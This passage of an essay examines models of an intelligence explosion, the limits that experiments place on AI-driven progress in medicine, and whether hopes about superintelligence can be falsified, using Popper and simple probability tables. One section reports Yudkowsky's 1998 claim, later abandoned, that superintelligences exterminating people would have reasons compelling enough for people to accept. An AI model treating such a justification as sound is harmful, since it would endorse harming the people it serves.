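Here *I* is the intelligence of the machines, dI/dt is how fast it rises, and the constant *c* sets the overall pace. If doubling the machines' intelligence doubles how fast they improve, *a* is 1. If the speed more than doubles, *a* is greater than 1, and if it less than doubles, *a* is less than 1.

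*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes how the growth of intelligence depends on *a*. When *a* is greater than 1, intelligence reaches infinity on a definite date. When *a* is exactly 1, it grows exponentially, so each doubling takes the same time. When *a* is less than 1, it may keep growing forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In the table, every case starts at an intelligence of 1, with *c* set to 1 and time measured in decades.

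| Time elapsed | *a* = ½ | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 years | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 years | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 years | 2.3 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 100 years | 36 | about 22,000 | – |

Doublings that take two years, then one year, then six months correspond to *a* = 2, and doublings that always take two years to *a* = 1. After five years the three columns are still close together, so someone measuring machine intelligence then would struggle to tell which future was coming.

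Hardly anybody expects intelligence to become infinite. Sandberg found that economists had often chosen equations that ruled out explosive growth, because infinite knowledge in a finite time is impossible. He thought this was a mistake, since a formula can describe growth well for a while and then stop working. That is also a reason to be cautious about predictions of explosive growth. A famous model from 1960 fitted past population growth to an explosive curve that reaches infinity in 2026, while the actual population is a little over eight billion.

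The formula treats improvement as continuous, but Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this leaves out the time each AI needs to design, build and train its successor. Ord calls this the generation time. If it can never fall below one month, at most twelve generations fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so intelligence cannot reach infinity by any date, however large the improvements are.

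If the generation time halves every round, by contrast, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and even a small, fixed improvement per round would be enough to reach infinity. The most extreme kind of explosion therefore depends on how short the wait between generations can get. Ord thinks this wait is very unlikely to approach zero. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but designing better training takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades.

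Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AIs took over the research, settle into very fast exponential growth and finally level off, in a more dramatic version of More's surge. Machines could still far surpass human intelligence before they ran out of better algorithms, chips or training data. He adds that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world.

Measuring *a* is difficult, partly because intelligence has no agreed unit. Recent studies therefore usually examine whether AIs could speed up AI research enough to overcome its growing difficulty. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from limited data that this difficulty would not prevent an explosion. Computing power could also be a limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas and may need more as the largest AI systems grow, but the evidence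 on this is mixed.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the answer depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. If it can do so easily, an explosion driven only by better software looks possible. If it can't, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for the same chips. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could set one off without AI. The paper reasonably considers this fairly implausible.

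AIs may also be unable to do every part of the research. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), long-run progress depends on whichever is slower, how fast the AIs' effective computing power grows or how fast the list of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Making AIs a thousand times cheaper to run would do little to speed up research if people still had to choose every experiment.

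### Do ideas run out?

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish in shallow water are caught first and the rest are deeper and more cautious. On this view, more intelligent researchers would still find each advance harder than the last. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort about eighteenfold.

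A reader who commented on *Summary*, a shorter account of the paper on a web forum, replied that ideas can get harder to find while progress accelerates. This only requires research effort to grow faster than the difficulty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year and that the effort AI could supply was growing about 25-fold a year. If that rate held once AIs could do researchers' work, their research effort would grow more in one year than the eighteen-fold increase that chip-making needed over 43 years.

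This is a strong reply to the fishing argument, but it assumes that human and AI research can be added together as if they were the same thing. It also counts only thinking, whereas some of the extra effort in chip research went into expensive equipment. Even with 25 times as many ideas, factories would still have to be built. Thorstad himself says that a process speeds up only as far as its slowest part allows. If a computer program can do nine-tenths of its work instantly but the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole program becomes only ten times faster.

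Another of his arguments depends heavily on how people measure intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but computers plainly did not become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only steady, linear gains. Ord points out that the usual chess rating is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so when the rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially. Both the linear and the exponential descriptions are correct, but neither measures how much more a machine could do for medicine.

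Thorstad also disputes the arguments for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers argued that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design, citing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer when the average person could not. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of a field, when easy discoveries remained. Bostrom had suggested in *Superintelligence* that machines might become easier to improve as they grew more intelligent, which gives *a* = 2 in his simplest model. His evidence was that computers had kept improving with roughly constant effort, but the effort had grown enormously.

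These are good objections to the arguments for an explosion, but they do not prove that there won't be one. The 2022 draft called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published version calls them "undersupported", which is more defensible. Thorstad is also arguing against a strong hypothesis, in which a long period of accelerating growth leaves machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025) defends a weaker one, a period of rapid technological progress once AIs can contribute to AI research.

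Most of the hopes require even less than that. They depend more on how much good the extra intelligence would do outside AI research.

### Thinkism

In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* editor, made the most common objection on his blog, The Technium. He accused believers in the singularity of "thinkism", his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Without experiments, prototypes and failures, he wrote, an intelligence "can have thoughts but not results". He expected a superhuman AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly, and to ask questions that no human would. But he thought it would take many generations of experiments on living organisms before anyone could try to make people immortal.

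Amodei answered this kind of objection in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined an AI smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, running in millions of copies at ten or more times human speed, which he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then considered the returns to intelligence, or how much faster or better a task gets done when only the intelligence applied to it increases. Extra intelligence can add little when something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

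He listed five things that could limit those returns. Cells, animals and machines can only work so fast. Some questions need data that nobody has. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and fears slow people down, and the laws of physics make some things impossible. Kelly and More might have agreed with most of this list.

Amodei nevertheless expected such an AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He gave two reasons. First, much of the progress in biology has come from a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, that scientists could often have made much earlier. About 25 years passed between when CRISPR was first seen in bacteria and when scientists used it to edit genes, and much of that delay seems to have happened mainly because no one had the right idea. Second, he thought that intelligence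 would gradually find ways around the other limits.

Suppose a drug project takes ten years, and 40 per cent of that time is spent choosing what to target in the body, designing a molecule and interpreting the results. An infinitely fast thinker would finish this work immediately, but the project would still take six years, so it would be only about 1.7 times faster.

A reply along Amodei's lines is that a more intelligent AI could also redesign the other 60 per cent. It might replace an animal test with a quicker one on human tissue, or find a measurement that shows within weeks whether a treatment is working. The last column shows the results if AI halves the time each remaining stage takes.

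| Stage | Today | Infinitely fast thinking | Redesigned tests as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 4 years | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Trials in people | 3 years | 3 years | 1½ years |
| Review by regulators | 1 year | 1 year | 6 months |
| Total | 10 years | 6 years | 3 years |

Clinical trials could conceivably take half as long if the drugs being tested worked better. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only about a quarter as many patients, and doctors can recruit them sooner. But a trial that has to find out whether patients are still healthy after two years will still take at least two years.

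The number of new drugs may matter more than how quickly each one is developed. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better thinking cut this to five in ten, the same trials would produce five times as many new drugs, even if no trial finished sooner. An AI could also run hundreds of projects at once. So biology could advance several times faster while each new treatment still took years to reach patients.

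Kelly is therefore right that there will be no instant cures, but this is a weak objection to Amodei, who never promised any and whose five to ten years start only once the country of geniuses exists. The size of the gain he forecasts is doubtful. To make a century of progress in a decade, the AI would have to find ways around nearly all the slow steps, and the table shows how much difference a few remaining ones would make.

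### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

By the end of 2026, some evidence on these arguments had come from mathematics, which depends almost entirely on thinking. Mathematicians don't have to recruit patients or wait for cells to grow, and a computer can often check their proofs. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. In early December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question about the possible shapes of space, and the main result was checked line by line in the proof-checking language Lean.

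A drug designed with AI can still take years to test. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, both to choose the protein it targets and to design the molecule. The company says it took only about 18 months to get from looking for a target to a candidate drug, which it announced in early 2021. It did not give the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage before approval, until 9 September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

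If that estimate is right, the whole project will have taken ten or eleven years, and the 18 months of discovery and design will have been about a seventh of it. Even an AI that did this part in an afternoon would save only 18 months. But the example does not refute Amodei, because the AI that designed rentosertib is far weaker than the models of 2026 and was not used to redesign the trials.

The use of AI in breast-cancer screening faced a similar delay, even though there was no drug to develop. An AI can read a mammogram in moments. Swedish researchers began enrolling women in a trial in 2021 to find out whether its help was safe and useful, and Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists working with AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it. The researchers then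 had to see how many cancers appeared between screenings. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer, but even with about 106,000 women in the trial, the difference could have been due to chance.

In March 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* had predicted that AI would speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, much less. Its overall forecast of a century of technological progress in less than a decade remains unproved. The results in mathematics make it harder to argue that AI cannot have deep new ideas, but they give little indication of how much those ideas will speed up progress elsewhere.

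### Which problems are like mathematics?

Better software is the hope on the early lists that is most like mathematics, because a computer can test much of it immediately. Moral wisdom also needs no laboratory. An AI that can find a new proof might well find the moral arguments Yudkowsky wanted, ones no human had thought of, but nobody has a program that checks whether a moral argument is correct.

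Such arguments may also be harder for AI to produce because there is no way to check them. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training AIs on problems whose answers a computer can mark, and that their performance may level off where this is impossible. Vinge earlier set a similar condition, that success must be objectively measurable. Even if a superintelligence discovered a moral truth, people might be unable to tell it from a clever mistake.

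Curing diseases, reversing ageing, mind uploading and molecular nanotechnology all require building things, trying them and seeing what goes wrong. Treatments for ageing are probably the slowest to test, because a direct trial of whether one lets sixty-year-olds live to 120 would take about sixty years. Researchers could instead look for changes in the blood or organs that predict a longer life, but they would first have to show that the prediction was reliable. The cheap goods and energy that Kurzweil expects would also require somebody to build the factories and solar panels.

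Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that even finished inventions take a long time to change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt them. Factories took around forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work around the new motors. Productivity rose only after they had done so, much as More had said of office computers.

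Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed about two-thirds of cases when independent researchers tested it. They also doubt that a superintelligence could predict wars and elections much better than skilled people do, because these events depend too much on chance. If so, greater intelligence would help little in politics, no matter how quickly people adopted it.

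Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that workers, including doctors and programmers, had started using chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganise. A sufficiently capable AI could also help with its own adoption, whereas a motor cannot redesign the factory around itself. AI companies can use their systems for AI research without anyone else having to change. The critics also saw no reason to think that the best human forecasters are close to the limit of what is possible.

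Later in 2025, people from both camps published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it were built and deployed soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether and when strong AGI will arrive. The history of electricity is good evidence about tools that people have to learn to use, but weaker evidence about a machine that could do the learning for them.

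Whichever side is right, people would still have to agree to the solutions. Poverty is the clearest example. The world already produces more than ten times what it would take to bring everyone up to the World Bank's extreme-poverty line of $3 a day. People remain below it for reasons that include war, bad government, lack of work and richer people being unwilling to pay. Cheaper food, medicine and energy would help them a great deal, as cheaper goods have before, but a government that steals foreign aid could also steal the benefits of superintelligence.

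Amodei accepts much of this. He is far less confident about poverty than about disease, and he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy as he expects it to favour health. Both sides in a war can get better advice from AI. That advice might help them find a compromise that suits both, but it might also help one side win.

Faster technology could make peace harder to keep. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the century after 1925 happening in ten years, with people still thinking at their normal speed. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". An AI adviser could have given President Kennedy more options in that time, but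 he would still have had to decide whether to trust it, and so would the Soviet leader.

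## Can the hopes be shown to be wrong?

People who disagree about how much laboratories and governments would slow a superintelligence down at least agree that evidence could settle the question. Some critics make the more basic complaint that the hopes are unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could count against them. They say believers can always answer that superintelligence has not arrived yet, or that a cleverer machine would have succeeded.

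The idea that a theory should be open to being shown wrong comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. As a young man in Vienna, he compared Einstein's theory of gravity with Freud's psychoanalysis. Einstein's theory implied that the sun would bend starlight by a different amount than Newton's theory did, so when Arthur Eddington measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, the result had to contradict at least one of them. Popper could think of no observation that would count against Freud's theory in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who jumps in to save it. A Freudian can explain the murder by a repressed desire and the rescue by the same desire turned to a better purpose, so the theory doesn't predict which of the two a man will do.

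Popper concluded that a scientific claim has to rule something out. He also insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*). Otherwise, people can decide after each failure that it did not matter.

An unfalsifiable claim may still be true. Popper thought that Copernicus's theory, in which the Earth goes round the sun, had no testable consequences at first and became scientific only when astronomers worked out how to test it. So even if the hopes are unfalsifiable, superintelligence might cure ageing. But the lack of a refutation would not be evidence for them.

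Critics complain that the hopes can't be shown to be wrong. They say that the hopes have no date, that believers move the dates, that believers define superintelligence as able to do anything, or that believers call the future unknowable while promising that it will be wonderful.

### No date, or a date that moves

The prediction "One day superintelligence will cure ageing" could come true, but nobody can show that it is wrong, because there is always a later day. Quinton (1967), in *Popper, Karl Raimund (1902–1994)*, explains that nobody can refute the claim that something exists somewhere at some time, because however many places and times people check, infinitely many remain. People can check the claim once it specifies a place and a time.

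*Karl Popper summoning demons*, a forum discussion, quotes Popper's example of a claim that nobody can refute, which is that there is a spell that summons the Devil. Even if a thousand spells fail, the next one might work. Popper considered counting a claim as scientific if somebody could in principle verify it, even if nobody could refute it, but he decided against this because the claim about the spell would then have counted as scientific.

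The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. A forecast of "within thirty years" can't be proved wrong if people keep repeating it, so Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a version of his NASA talk, added that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that if it was not coming, people might see computer hardware performance start to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of anything better. When Vinge ranked his scenarios in September 1998, he put "no Singularity" second, behind a very sudden Singularity.

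The same essay says that if the singularity can happen, it will. This claim is not refuted if the singularity has yet to happen, since it still may, or if it never happens, since that would only show that the singularity was impossible.

An undated claim can still have good reasons behind it. In the blog post *Superintelligence*, Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, responded to a January 2022 newspaper article about AI that would be a billion times smarter than the human brain by mid-century. The article also quoted Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, who expected the next century to bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the current rate. Bengio saw no scientific basis for such forecasts. But he was confident, without giving a date, that people could build AIs smarter than themselves. He argued that the brain is a machine and that an artificial one could have more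 memory and fewer biases. He thought it far from certain that anyone could build AIs that were wildly smarter.

Bengio advised readers to trust a forecast less the more precise it looks, whereas Popper preferred precise claims. Both are right. "Superintelligence will arrive in 2045" is easier to refute than "superintelligence will arrive this century", but it is also less likely to be true, because it is wrong whenever the vaguer claim is wrong and also if superintelligence arrives in any other year this century. A precise date is therefore useful for testing a forecaster but a poor basis for long-term plans.

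Believers may also revise a predicted date after it passes, and sometimes they should. In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws implied. They kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, calculated where it must be, and found Neptune there in 1846. Popper approved because their explanation led to a new prediction that could have failed. He criticized Marxists because, when capitalism did not collapse first in the most developed countries as they had expected, they blamed counter-revolutionaries without making a new prediction.

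The same test works for AI. Suppose a forecaster's predicted date for human-level AI passes without it, and she explains that it needs computers a hundred times faster than she had thought. She has made a new claim, which people can check once such computers exist. If she says instead that society was not ready, but cannot say what a ready society would look like, she has only delayed the test, because nobody can check her explanation.

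Kurzweil's forecasts are hard to show wrong, although he gives plenty of dates. Fisher and Severini explain that he expects each technology to improve rapidly, level off and then be replaced by another, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. If one technology stalls, he can say that its successor has not arrived yet. To make this claim testable, he would have to say how long a gap between technologies would count against it.

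Some dates were targets rather than forecasts. In the 1998 debate on Vinge's essay, Yudkowsky mentioned that his T-shirts said "Singularity 2005" and explained that this was a target. His guess was the same as Vinge's, 2005 to 2030, but he would not have been surprised if the singularity had come the next day, so hardly anything that happened before 2030 could have contradicted his expectations.

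### A machine that can do anything

If a superintelligence failed to cure ageing, a believer could say that it was not really a superintelligence. Like the Freudian's explanation of the two men at the water, this reply cannot be shown to be wrong. It also goes beyond Bostrom's definition, which requires a superintelligence to far outperform people but not to succeed at everything.

Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, objects that a smarter-than-human machine "that can do it all" is a dream and not a technology. The objection is fair to Clemmensen, who expected people to achieve anything that physics allows, but not to Amodei, who listed five things that would limit even a country of geniuses. Heaven's phrase combines two separate ideas, since a machine can be smarter than people without being able to do everything.

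Vague definitions make the hopes even harder to disprove. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* argues that definitions of AGI mostly suit the people who give them. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said he has no short definition. In a leaked agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

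A useful test of these hopes has to concern the benefit itself. An accountant could check a company's profit, but the company might earn $100 billion by selling office software, while a machine that ended malaria might earn almost nothing because most people with malaria are poor. Someone who hopes that superintelligence will end malaria could say how it would do so, how soon after its arrival, and which obstacles it would have to overcome.

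### Unknowable and wonderful

Yudkowsky gave the clearest example in the 1998 debate of calling the future both unknowable and good. He answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question, when asked what life would be like after the singularity, and "Yes" when asked whether the singularity was a good thing. He admitted that he could not model it, but relied on his argument that superintelligences would work out what is good, and added that they would think of any rational objection themselves. In his view, if they exterminated you, their reasons would be so compelling that you would agree to die if you were as intelligent as they were.

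On this view, even the death of everyone on Earth would not show that he was wrong. He did say that the argument assumed moral questions have true answers, and that if they do not, he could be "suicidally wrong". He gave up the argument within a few years.

Vinge replied that Yudkowsky's comments moved him deeply, and that this was a reason to be careful. He observed that many of the most successful ideologies had told people that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not it was true, though he added that sometimes it is true.

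Other participants attacked the idea that the future was unknowable. Broderick quoted Anders Sandberg's complaint about people who picture the singularity as a leap beyond human understanding. Sandberg said they often end a discussion by saying that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, just as religious believers end one with "It is the Will of God". Bostrom objected on practical grounds that the idea left people no reason to steer towards a good singularity.

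Bostrom thought that people could foresee quite a lot. A superintelligence would have the power to reshape the world to suit its goals, so anyone who knew those goals would know roughly where the world was heading. Similarly, someone watching a grandmaster play a beginner can predict who will win without predicting any of the moves, but only because they know the grandmaster wants to win. People can therefore consistently say that the future will be good but its details are unknowable, provided they have some reason to think that the machines will have good goals. Without such a reason, not knowing the details is as much a reason for fear as for hope.

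Michael Nielsen pointed out that people can make predictions without being certain, by judging some futures more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but well-informed people thought it very likely.

Vinge had suggested that people would understand superhuman minds no better than goldfish understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot grasp any abstract idea. People can, so somebody could explain a superhuman mind to them, even if it took a long time. He also noted that Vinge enjoyed imagining the world after the singularity, and so could hardly believe that it was completely unknowable. Hanson complained that Vinge's fans regularly scolded people for trying to analyse that world, and he asked Vinge to scold the fans for doing so.

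Vinge conceded most of his position but not all of it. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still felt intuitively that superhuman minds would be beyond human understanding, but he was prepared to defend only the claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". He had even come to find it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person's, but would have extraordinarily good intuition to draw on. He wrote that if the transition was slow, it would be "a matter of life and death" for people to speculate about such minds.

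On 7 September 1998, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him on this point, and turned to speed. He said most people would accept that almost anything might happen in a billion years, but Vinge was squeezing it into a few years. Vinge had allowed that the transition might be slower. Hanson replied that this showed Vinge was reasonable, but that Vinge still needed to give an argument.

If the future is only harder to understand than the past, as Vinge's milder claim holds, then believers who promise an end to disease can be asked how it will happen. They can't excuse themselves by saying that the future is impossible to understand.

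### Testing a forecast before its date

Critics have recently made the same charge against fears about superintelligence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) direct it at Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want the book's predictions to follow from a theory that also makes testable predictions about earlier systems, though they do not ask for evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence. It is reasonable to ask this of both the fears and the hopes.

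The hopes can be shown to be wrong because they take the same form as other scientific predictions. Popper observed that most of these say "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict an eclipse on a certain day without an "if", but only because they combine general laws with facts about where the sun, moon and Earth are now. Nobody can test the whole claim "if someone builds a safe superintelligence, it will end ageing" until someone builds one. However, the claim relies on premises about the present, such as that more intelligence speeds up medical research, and people can test those with existing AIs.

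In his email of 7 September, Hanson tested one of Vinge's premises against economic history. Vinge had argued that people progress faster than evolution because they can simulate the world in their heads, and that computers would run such simulations faster still. Hanson reduced this to the claim that progress speeds up as processors get faster. From roughly a hundred thousand years ago until about a century ago, growth sped up greatly while human brains ran at the same speed. In the following century, computers became enormously faster but growth hardly changed. The simple version of the claim fails in both periods. Vinge could have sensibly replied that computers were not yet doing the thinking, but that would be a new premise.

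Popper would have doubted that anyone could forecast humanity's future. Eclipses are predictable because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and society is neither. He also warned against mistaking trends for laws, since a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. This is a good objection to Kurzweil, who calls his main trend the "Law of Accelerating Returns".

Popper's other argument is less damaging to these hopes. He held that no society can predict its own future knowledge, because anyone who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it. But believers do not need to describe a discovery to expect one. Nobody knows what a cure for Alzheimer's disease will consist of, yet people can estimate the chance that researchers will find one by 2040.

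A forecast about AI, unlike a forecast of an eclipse, can help bring about what it predicts. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. So if superintelligence arrives when predicted, that will not prove that the reasoning behind the date was sound.

Critics can also demand too much. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whom Popper taught, argued that if nobody had found Neptune, astronomers would have kept Newton's laws and blamed the Earth's atmosphere, or a belt of asteroids that hid the planet. In his view, scientists abandon a major theory only when the research based on it gradually stops making progress. By that standard, a believer does not have to give up everything after one missed date. But the believer should become less confident, and it is possible to work out by how much.

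### What waiting does to a probability

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence will arrive within 30 years, spread evenly over the period, and a 50 per cent chance that it will come later or never. Each of the 30 years then accounts for 1⅔ percentage points. After 25 years without superintelligence, the five remaining years still account for 8⅓ points and "later or never" for 50. The chance that it arrives in those five years is therefore 8⅓ divided by 58⅓, or about 14 per cent.

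| Years without superintelligence | Chance that it arrives by year 30 | Chance of later or never |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 20 | 25% | 75% |
| 25 | about 14% | about 86% |
| 30 | 0% | 100% |

The forecaster can honestly become more excited and less confident at the same time. At the start, the chance that superintelligence would arrive in the next five years was only about 8 per cent. After 25 years of waiting, the chance that it will arrive in the next five years is 14 per cent. But the chance that it arrives by the original 30-year deadline has fallen from 50 per cent to 14 per cent.

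It matters how the forecaster splits the 50 per cent between "later" and "never". Suppose it was 30 per cent for later and 20 per cent for never. After 30 years of waiting, these become 60 and 40 per cent, so the chance of never has doubled. Unless other evidence offsets this, a believer who moves the date back by 30 years and still gives "never" only 20 per cent has not taken the wait into account.

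There may well be other evidence. At year 25, the odds that superintelligence will arrive in the next five years are one to six, or 14 per cent. Suppose that AIs then begin to prove famous theorems, and that this is three times as likely if superintelligence will arrive in those five years as it is otherwise. The odds become three to six, or 33 per cent. People will disagree about whether three is the right number, but that is at least a specific disagreement.

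In Popper's strict sense, a forecast of 50 per cent is not falsifiable, since it is compatible with either result. Evidence can still raise or lower it, which is enough for most purposes. The larger difficulty is the source of the initial estimate. Bostrom based the dates in his 2014 book on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini point out that in one survey only 31 per cent of the people asked replied, and that about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. People who attend such conferences probably take superintelligence more seriously than most.

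### Six claims

Some of the claims that people have made about superintelligence are much easier to test than others.

| Claim | Who made it | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress speeds up as processors get faster | Vinge, as Hanson read him | Now. Economic history counts against it |
| AI systems will work out novel insights in 2026 | Altman | Now. It came true |
| Robots the size of blood cells will reverse ageing in the 2020s | Kurzweil | Later, at the end of 2029 |
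| Greater-than-human intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030 | Vinge | Later, at the end of 2030, if people agree on what counts |
| The next century will bring 20,000 years of progress | Gawdat, whom Bengio criticised | No. Nobody has said how to measure a year of progress |
| If the singularity can happen, it will | Vinge | No. It fits every possible result |

Nobody can test Gawdat's claim about 20,000 years of progress until somebody defines a year of progress, although its number and deadline make it look more scientific than Vinge's last claim. Gawdat could make it testable by choosing a measure, such as the number of diseases that doctors can cure. Vinge's last claim can't be tested unless it is given a date.

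The table also shows that some of the hopes can be falsified. Kurzweil's claim about tiny robots, for example, could clearly be shown to be wrong. The largest promises, such as an end to all the world's problems, are the hardest to falsify because they rarely come with a date or a measure.

### Sceptics who move the goalposts

People who doubt the hopes can protect their views from evidence in the same ways. Fisher and Severini call those who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". They divide each camp into strong and weak forms. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil think the change is inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom think it likely if progress continues and superintelligence is possible. Weak skeptics offer rival forecasts. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think nobody can usefully forecast so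 far ahead.

Fisher and Severini argue that the two camps disagree about three questions that no scientific proof can settle: whether something non-biological can be intelligent, how far ahead people can sensibly forecast, and whether technological progress will speed up, stay steady or stall. They rightly think this leaves the transformationalists with a lot to justify. But Popper thought nobody could prove any scientific theory, so proof is too high a standard.

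Evidence can bear on the question about progress. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, so research effort would have to grow by about 5.5 per cent a year just to keep progress steady. This is a problem for the view that progress speeds up by itself, though AI might supply the extra effort.

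Some sceptics hold that only living things can be intelligent. If this is true by definition, no machine could count against it. It is the reverse of the believer's claim that a machine that fails was never a superintelligence. It also does little damage to the hopes, because a patient cured of cancer would care little whether the machine that found the cure was truly intelligent.

Theodore Modis, a weak sceptic and a long-standing rival of Kurzweil's, thinks that growth that looks exponential is usually the first half of a curve that will level off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and still rising. Modis had said that his number was only notional and that new data could change the curve. That was honest, but if he can raise the ceiling whenever the data reach it,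 his theory is as hard to refute as a prediction whose date keeps moving.

The most familiar move among sceptics is to say that AI will never do some task and then, once it does, to say that the task never needed intelligence. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not. Hofstadter had a point, because Deep Blue could only play chess. His revision resembles the discovery of Neptune more than the Marxists' excuses, because people could check its implication that a machine could be superb at chess and useless at everything else. But a sceptic who has revised their view in this way for chess, translation and mathematics should be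 less sure about the next task they say AI will never do.

The economist Daron Acemoglu shows how a sceptic can avoid the problem. He limited his forecast of AI's economic effects to ten years, so people will be able to check it. In 2024 he also argued that AI which learns from people will not outperform them where there is no good information about the right result. AI's recent successes in mathematics do not refute this, because a computer can often check whether a proof is right. He stated this condition before those successes, so it does not look like an excuse.

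The recent proofs are strong evidence against anyone who said that machines would never have deep ideas. They are much weaker evidence against Max More and Kevin Kelly, who expected very clever machines but thought the benefits would come slowly. Believers expected clever machines too, so the proofs cannot show which side is right. To find out, people need to look at something the two sides forecast differently, such as whether new drugs get from the first human trial to approval much faster once AIs design the trials.

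## How well have past forecasts about AI done?

People have predicted dates for thinking machines since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed, so these forecasts can be checked even though most disagreements about superintelligence can't be settled yet. This record helps in judging the dates people give now, but much less in judging what superintelligence would do for people, because very few forecasters ever predicted when a benefit would arrive.

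### Simon, Newell and Good

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a speech to operations researchers that he had prepared with Allen Newell, his partner in writing some of the first AI programs. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the following ten years.

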